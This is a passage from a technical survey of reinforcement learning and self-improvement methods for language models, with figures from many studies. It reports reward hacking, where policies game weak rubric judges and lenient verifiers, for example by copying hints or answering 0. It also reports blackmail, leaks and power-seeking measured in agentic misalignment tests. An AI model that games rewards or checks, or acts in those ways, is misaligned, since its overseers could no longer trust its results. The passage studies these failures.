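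| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update size, GRPO | Update size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The update sizes follow from a result that Bay and Yearick prove for right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO's update on a question points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and its length is scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards. If GRPO did not divide by this standard deviation, the scaling factor would be its square.

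Groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong provide no training signal, and they are common. If the policy gets a question right half the time, less than 1% of groups of eight will be unanimous, but if it gets the question right 5% of the time, 66% will be. Using recorded solve rates for more than 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. Larger groups also help, but they take more compute. To get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, a question the policy gets right half the time needs 11 responses, and one it gets right 5% of the time needs 69.

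Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy questions more weight relative to the rest. In the table, a question with one correct answer gets 66% of the largest update under GRPO and 44% without the division. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division because its developers regard the extra weight as a bias. But this bias may be useful. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each simulated prompt had a single parameter of its own, whereas all prompts share parameters in a language model, so the result may not carry over.

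A second bias can favour longer responses. GRPO's original objective averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. *OR Else* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO with a correction that uses tokens more efficiently. Lanchantin and colleagues left out the averaging to avoid this bias.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. When DeepSeek first used GRPO, it sampled 64 responses to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions and scored them with a reward model. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Lambert notes that KL penalties have since become less common, and many developers who train reasoning models with verifiers switch them off.

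### Online DPO and exploration

DPO also works online. The policy generates at least two responses to each prompt, an outside judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on the new pair with the DPO loss. In online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the judge is a separate language model. Developers can change the judge's criteria by rewriting its instructions, without collecting new labels or retraining a reward model.

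Lanchantin and colleagues instead built preference pairs from groups of responses. For open-ended prompts, they used the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest as the chosen and rejected ones. For mathematics, they drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and skipped the prompt if the answers were all correct or all incorrect. They skipped roughly half of the mathematics prompts in a batch for this reason, so online DPO loses prompts as GRPO does. The DPO loss can use responses from earlier policies, which makes semi-online training easy, but a falling loss does not guarantee a rising reward.

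All these methods learn only from responses that the policy happens to produce. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail badly. In the paper's example, there are only two possible responses, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO cannot learn that this response is better until it samples it, and the number of rounds this may take grows exponentially as the KL coefficient $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is about 134,000 rounds.

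XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds one term to the online DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, and the new term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses. This pushes the policy towards responses that the reference model would rarely write, while the preference labels still determine which of those responses are worth keeping. XPO performed as well as other forms of online DPO while using much less preference data, though Xie and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

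### What can supply the score

| Signal | What it can score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Anything a person can assess | Errors that the raters cannot spot |
| Reward model | Any response, with one number | Faults in responses unlike its training data |
| Rubric-based judge | A list of criteria, one by one | Faults that nobody listed |
| Verifier | Final answers, test results, stated constraints | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and inputs that the tests omit |

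People are too slow and expensive to rate every response in a long training run, so a reward model trained on their judgements usually rates the responses instead.

A rubric-based judge is a language model that checks a response against criteria written for that prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and last, it earns 0.7. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared how such judges and a panel of three leading models apply rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

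The choice of prompts matters when a verifier provides the reward. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions because a policy can earn the reward by guessing. They also combined two reward signals in the same batch, using a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for everyday requests.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Measuring true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

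The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where the KL divergence measures the distance from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants. This $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is not the KL coefficient. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

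Part of the cause is that optimisation selects for responses the proxy overrates as well as for good ones. Gao and colleagues show that simple random noise in the proxy would only slow the gains in the gold score, so the fall in that score needs another explanation, such as the proxy's lower accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

The standard countermeasure, a KL penalty, performed poorly in their tests. It raised the proxy score PPO reached at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality was the same as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Another countermeasure is to keep the reward model current. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of older data.

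Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in methods with a reward model also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

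$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm also means that data has steeply diminishing returns. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the square root of $\log M$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ itself fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule for a policy trained with RL.

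### Gaming a rubric

Reward hacking is the more general name for a policy raising its training reward while doing worse at the real task. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO and a rubric-based judge. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

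Both judges made the same kinds of error. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, credited responses with claims they never made, and accepted a related point in place of the right one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

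However, a stronger judge cannot make up for a bad rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Just over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, which are harder to list in full than the things a good answer contains.

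Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They had the policy write responses while it was shown the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. As long as this gap narrows, the policy is absorbing the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly so, and with the weaker judge it gave no sign that quality had peaked.

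### Gaming a verifier

A verifier's mistakes matter most when it accepts wrong answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares deliberately degraded verifiers with an exact one, which gives the true reward for every response. Training with one verifier that erred towards acceptance reduced the policy's true reward in every repeated run, and policies exploited a second one even more. A verifier's overall error rate can therefore be misleading if it does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections.

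Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain how the damage from verifier errors grows. A verifier that accepts some wrong answers rewards them as much as correct ones, so each update reinforces both in proportion to how often the policy produces them. As wrong answers make up more of the accepted answers, they also make up more of the next update. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose throughout when wrong answers initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the beginning when they made up 50%.

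They then tested an extreme case with a language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

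Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from the training record alone whether the answers the verifier accepted were right or wrong, because the responses, rewards and updates would be the same in both cases. A KL penalty, or any other adjustment that uses only the policy and the verifier, also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones.

Fixing this requires information from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers to see whether they were actually correct, then added a correction that makes the wrong ones less likely. They removed the part of the correction that would have slowed the rise in the acceptance rate, so that probability moves from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The audits in this experiment were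 always right and the model had only one shortcut to unlearn, so a real task with many shortcuts may need more auditing.

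## How does a model train on its own judgements?

A self-improvement method has to separate a model's better responses from its worse ones without an outside judge. The model can grade responses when prompted, apply written principles to them, or compare the probabilities it assigns to each response. Other methods train the model to prefer demonstrations to its own earlier responses, or reward the answer it gives most often. All of these methods still need outside inputs, such as prompts, seed data or principles.

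### Grading its own responses

The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, which the email example followed, depends on its judging prompt. Under this prompt, the model gives a response up to five points, added one at a time, from the first for basic relevance to the last for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification before it gives the total.

The wording of this prompt greatly affects how well the model's scores match human rankings. Before the model was trained to grade, its scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. With a different prompt, which asked it to pick one of five descriptions of quality, agreement was 26.6%, so far below chance that many of the scores were probably tied. Fine-tuning on the grading examples raised agreement under the better prompt to 78.7%.

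In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answered them and graded its own answers as in the email example. The first round produced 3,964 preference pairs and the second 6,942. After fine-tuning on the human seed data, which Yuan and colleagues count as the first of three iterations, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.94%. It rose to 15.38% after one round of training on the policy's own judgements and to 20.44% after a second. The policy's agreement with human rankings also rose, to 81.7%, although none of the new pairs were examples of grading.

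The higher win rate may be partly due to length, because the final model's responses were 2.3 times as long as the first model's, and judges tend to rate longer responses higher. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and last iterations. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution.

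The loop's outside inputs were the seed data, the prompt-writing model and Claude 2, another company's model, which was used to compare saved versions of the policy and determine when each round of training should stop.

### Judging its own grades

Self-rewarding improves the model's grading only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains this skill directly by having the model judge its own judgements. In each round, the model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every response 11 times. The average grades determine the preference pairs, as before.

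For each prompt, the model then picks the response whose grades varied most. It compares the judgements of that response two at a time and chooses the one that applied the scoring criteria more accurately. It makes every comparison in both orders, because it tends to favour the judgement in one position. A rating method similar to the one used to rank chess players turns the results into a score for each judgement, and the best and worst judgements form a second kind of preference pair. DPO trains the model on both kinds.

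The method also counteracts the drift towards long responses. It uses the shortest of the responses that score close to the top as the chosen one and the longest of those near the bottom as the rejected one.

Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. In both cases, about 2.5 points of the gain came from fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples before the first round.

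The model's grading improved less than its writing. On pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the model's agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 56.0% to 57.4%. When the model picked the best and worst of seven responses, which is closer to its task in the loop, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%. Self-rewarding reached almost the same figure by its last round but lagged in earlier rounds, so it learned from worse pairs for most of its training.

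Judging its own judgements also biased the model towards higher grades. After one round, it preferred the judgement with the higher grade in 97.7% of comparisons, up from 63.0%. Average grades rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. The model therefore trained only on pairs of responses in the last two rounds. The outside inputs were the grading examples, 20,000 prompts written by another model, and a starting model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

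### Applying written principles

Written principles can specify what a model should and should not do more precisely than a grading prompt that describes quality in general terms. This approach began at Anthropic with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a two-phase method that replaces human labels for harmful responses with 16 short principles.

The first phase starts with a model that has been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its response under a randomly selected principle, noting that using the neighbour's wifi would invade their privacy and might be illegal. It rewrites the response to refuse the request and explain why. It repeats the critique and revision four times for each prompt. SFT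 on the revisions produces the starting policy for the second phase.

In the second phase, this policy generates two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both, along with a principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. Its probabilities for the two options become the label, so an uncertain judgement has less influence than a confident one. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the policy trains against it with RL.

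Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human labels for harm. The new models also almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favours the new models, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the workers who produced the older human labels were not. Too much training made the models harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

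Constitutional AI still used human labels for helpfulness, as well as 42,496 harmful prompts written by people. The feedback model was usually a separate pretrained model, so the method fits the definition of self-improvement only loosely.

### Building tasks from a specification

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar et al., 2026) removed most of these outside inputs. It starts with a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. A single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, writes the training tasks, checks them, answers them and grades the answers.

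1. **Scenarios.** The model receives a list of 12 domains and three sources of misbehaviour. It describes contrasts between good and bad conduct and develops them into situations. After a separate call to the model removes weak or repetitive ones, 935 scenarios remain.
2. **Tasks.** The model takes a scenario and a section of the specification and writes a pair of prompts that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act. It also writes a grading rubric for each prompt and examples of good and bad responses.
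3. **Checks.** The model confirms that the good response passes the rubric and the bad ones fail, and that the rubric and the good response follow the specification. It then answers both prompts itself, and the pair is too easy unless at least one answer fails a criterion. If a check fails, the model revises the task and tries again.
4. **Training.** The 7,137 accepted pairs provide 14,274 prompts for either SFT or RL.

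The reward is the share of rubric criteria that a response meets, multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections that it satisfies. A response that meets four of five criteria and satisfies six of the eight sections gets a reward of $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$.

For SFT, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt with the specification in context. The response with the best rubric score among those that satisfy every section becomes the training example, along with its reasoning. If none does, the prompt is dropped. RL uses GRPO and grades only the final response, so it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning.

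All the training tasks are single-turn chats, but two of the main tests have the model use tools over many steps. AgentHarm measures how far the model carries out harmful requests. Agentic Misalignment makes the model an email agent that is about to be replaced and measures how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks or lethal actions.

| Test | Original model | SIGMA with SFT | SIGMA with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
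| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Power-seeking behaviour (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 91.5 | 92.1 | 88.4 |
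| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 86.8 | 84.7 | 87.0 |

The safety gains were large, but performance fell slightly in other areas. SFT lowered scores on graduate-level science by about three points, and RL lowered scores on instruction following by about the same amount.

To find out how much the elaborate tasks contribute, Zhang and colleagues had the model write simpler prompts directly from the list of domains. They then trained it on reasoning that cited the specification, a method called deliberative alignment. With SFT, this lowered the Agentic Misalignment score to 11.6, so reasoning about the specification accounts for much of the improvement even without SIGMA's tasks. STAR-1, a curated safety dataset that relies on stronger outside models, lowered the score only to 27.2. SIGMA's full dataset is much larger than STAR-1, but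 SIGMA still reached 9.8 with one task pair per scenario, which makes the datasets about equal in size, so size does not explain the difference. Two pairs per scenario gave 1.1, better than the full dataset.

The reward needs both the specification score and the rubric score. RL with the specification score alone raised the AgentHarm harm score to 26.7, worse than the original model's, and RL with the rubric score alone barely improved the Agentic Misalignment score. Skipping the checks and revisions raised the Agentic Misalignment score after RL from 9.0 to 20.3.

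The content of the specification matters too. A version with only the safety principles reduced misbehaviour the most, but completion of harmless tasks fell to 66.8. Listing only the principles' titles worked less well than explaining the principles. Explaining the values behind the principles gave similar results to adding detailed rules.

The improvement also depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the SFT version's Agentic Misalignment score rose from 3.8 to 38.4, still less than half the original model's score.

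SIGMA needs no human labels or collected prompts, but people supply the specification, the list of domains and the instructions for writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues adapted their specification partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They warn that the method reinforces the model's own reading of the document, so flawed values in it could become stronger. They ran only one round, and the model may have behaved better because it recognised some of the tests.

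### Using its own probabilities as a reward

A model trained with DPO already contains a reward, because the scaled log-ratio of a response scores it without any judging prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this to rank the model's own responses. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores each one by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{previous}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

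where $\pi_{\text{previous}}$ is the reference model from the last round of DPO and $|y|$ is the length of the response. The first term is high for responses that the last round made much more likely, so DICE extends whatever that round taught.

That includes a preference for longer responses. Without the second term, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE sets $\alpha$ so that the average length difference is close to zero. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses then form a preference pair, and DPO trains the current policy on these pairs mixed with some of the original ones. The policy at the start of each round also serves as that round's reference model.

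Two rounds raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.02 points for a Zephyr model and 9.35 points for a Llama 3 model.

| Method, after two rounds | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Grading by prompt, as in self-rewarding | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate responses that are all fairly good. They chose $\beta$ for each method based on its AlpacaEval 2 results, which may inflate those scores, but DICE also led on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions. On 500 pairs of the Zephyr model's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data.

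DICE needs a preference dataset for the first round of DPO. It still needs that data afterwards, since an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best for Zephyr. A model trained only on new pairs may keep reinforcing its existing errors.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, turn the same log-ratios into preference labels. In the DPO example with summaries A and B, the margin was 0.3, which means that the policy itself gives A a $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, chance of being the better one. SAIL mixes this probability with the recorded preference:

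$$q = \lambda\, p_{\text{policy}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{data}}$$

If the dataset records A as the winner and $\lambda = 0.3$, A wins with probability $0.3 \times 0.57 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.87$. SAIL also adds terms to the DPO gradient, because changing the policy also changes its labels and responses.

Ding and colleagues compared three versions on a model with half a billion parameters:

| Version | Added responses | Added preferences | Win-rate gain over DPO | Extra training time |
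|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | From the dataset | From the policy | 3.9% | 12% |
| DPP | From the policy | From the policy | 11.6% | 86% |
| DPR | From the policy | From a reward model | 11.4% | 189% |

Of DPO, DDP and DPP, only DPP has the policy both write new responses and label them. On Llama 3 8B, it beat the dataset's chosen responses 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for DPO. DDP, which relabels old responses, won only 36.4% of the time, so relabelling is not a reliable substitute for writing new responses. DPP became unstable when the policy's labelled responses made up more than about 30% of the mixture, so most of its training signal still came from the original preference dataset.

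### Preferring demonstrations to its own past responses

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) trains a model without judging its answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with an SFT model and reuse its training data. In each round, the latest version of the model answers the prompts in that dataset. A loss like DPO's then trains the next version, always with the original demonstration as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one.

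In one example, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration says no current data is available and names buses as the traditional choice. The SFT model instead gives exact percentages for cars and public transport. SFT would only make the demonstration more likely, whereas SPIN also makes the model's own answer less likely.

With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The model's score for multi-turn conversation on MT-Bench rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. More SFT on the same dataset either did not help or made the model worse. SPIN performed about as well as DPO with 62,000 additional preference pairs, so it extracted information from the demonstrations that SFT had missed.

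The demonstrations also limit how far SPIN can improve a model. Chen and colleagues prove that training converges only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, at which point the chosen and rejected responses are indistinguishable. SPIN also needs a demonstration for every prompt, which self-rewarding does not. Because the demonstrations determine every preference, it is debatable whether SPIN counts as a self-improvement method.

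### Rewarding the most common answer

When questions have short answers, a model can also get a training signal by answering the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal for test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses.

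The rewards can be mostly right even if the label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 7, but 10 of the 64 responses give 9, six give 7, and the other 48 are scattered among different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 10 and gives nothing to the six, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 48. Three quarters of the rewards are therefore accurate, although the update still makes 9 more likely.

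Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on others. A smaller Qwen model's single answers eventually became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, because the votes improved during training.

Other models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. Voting is unlikely to select the right answer when a model rarely produces it. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the 7B Qwen model lost 1.4 points.

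The only outside inputs during training are the questions and a program that extracts and compares final answers. Nothing corrects a common wrong answer, so each round of training can increase its share of the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by checking answers with tools, which provide an outside signal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong label. The first is that the model's most common answer would be correct over many samples, but a different answer won among the few it drew. A close vote is a warning of this, so their method makes smaller updates on questions with close votes. It matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 tests. The second is that the model's most common answer is wrong however many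 samples it draws. This generally cannot be detected from the votes alone, because a model that is consistently wrong agrees with itself as much as one that is consistently right.

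## How far can a model improve without outside feedback?

On problems with definite answers, a model that trains on its own judgements can improve as much as one trained with the correct answers. The model usually stops improving after a few rounds, and long training runs often reverse the gains. How much a model improves depends mainly on how well it can tell its good responses from its bad ones.

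### The generation-verification gap

Filtering a model's own answers helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, then judges its own answers and keeps 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 right and 20 wrong, so 73% of the kept answers are right. A model that learned to reproduce them would gain 13 percentage points. If the model instead kept 95% of the wrong answers, it would keep 54 right and 38 wrong, and the share of right answers would fall to 59%.

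Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this gain the generation-verification gap. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of the responses that a policy $\pi$ produces, and let $\pi^{g}$ be the same distribution after a judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted it. The gap is

$$\text{gap}(\pi, g) = J(\pi^{g}) - J(\pi)$$

In self-improvement, the policy and the judge are the same model. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

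$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(\pi, g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(\pi^{g}) - J_x(\pi)}{U_{\max} - J_x(\pi)}\right]$$

Here $J_x$ is the average quality on prompt $x$ and $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality. If the model in the example is right 60% of the time on every question, its relative gap is 13/40, or about 32%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families by sampling 128 responses per prompt and having the model judge each one. On mathematics, the smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, gained nothing under nearly every judging method. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute when the model reasoned before giving a score, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

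Filtering its own answers does not always improve a model's performance, even when a task is easier to check than to solve. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained anything. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point for every Qwen2 model, probably because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also can't check the answer.

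If the judge in the example stayed equally accurate, each round would multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.8, and accuracy would climb from 60% to 73%, 83% and 90%. But the wrong answers that survive a round are the ones the judge accepts, so the next round removes fewer. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models' improvement in the first round came from learning the required answer format, which has little to do with judgement.

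The responses also became less varied. Over the rounds, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose when the model had a few attempts but fell when it had many. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and that training therefore eliminated them.

### Sharpening what the model already rates highly

Without outside feedback, training cannot add information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gains from self-improvement come from knowledge that the model has but cannot easily use. A language model can quickly compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response may require an enormous search. Sharpening trains the model to put more probability on the responses it already rates highly, so that it produces them without the search.

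The rating can be a grade, a vote or a measure of confidence. The theorems use the simplest choice, the log-probability of the response under the starting model. With that as the reward, the standard KL-penalised objective has the solution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

If one response starts out twice as likely as another, it ends up four times as likely at $\beta = 1$ and about 2,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula does not depend on which response is correct, so sharpening improves a model only if its highly rated responses also tend to be its good ones.

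The theorems make three main demands on the model:

- **Coverage.** The starting model must already give its top-rated response a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues measure this by the average of one divided by that probability. If the probability is 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient.
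- **Capacity.** The model being trained must be able to represent the sharpened distribution.
- **A margin.** For the RL version, the top response must be more probable than every other response by some fixed factor. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples does not need this.

RL that deliberately explores, as XPO does, can avoid the dependence on coverage, though only if the class of models has a suitable structure.

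Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable ones. On the MATH benchmark, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 19% higher, in relative terms, than that of the original model when it always picked the most likely next token. Choosing the most probable response sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak to rate responses reliably or because short responses, which leave out the reasoning, are more probable.

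He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed sharpening directly when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, with the model's own confidence as the reward. The model's top answer changed between right and wrong in only three of the 25 runs. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

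### When longer runs collapse

Majority-vote training rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. At first, it often works as well as training with the correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With two of the three training sets, the majority-vote model matched the best held-out accuracy of the model trained with correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly three quarters of the other model's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped.

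After the collapse, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question. This reliably wins the vote because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of responses that earned full reward, both from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. In the first, the model worked out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the second, it derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then also answered 0.

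Other measures of a model's confidence also fail as rewards, but in different ways. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five such rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about each next token, led to repetition. Voting and a measure called self-certainty degraded most slowly. Nearly every setting tested eventually got worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

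Runs of 600 steps stayed stable when the model trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed when it trained on 512 or more. In one run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority vote was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on other benchmarks still rose.

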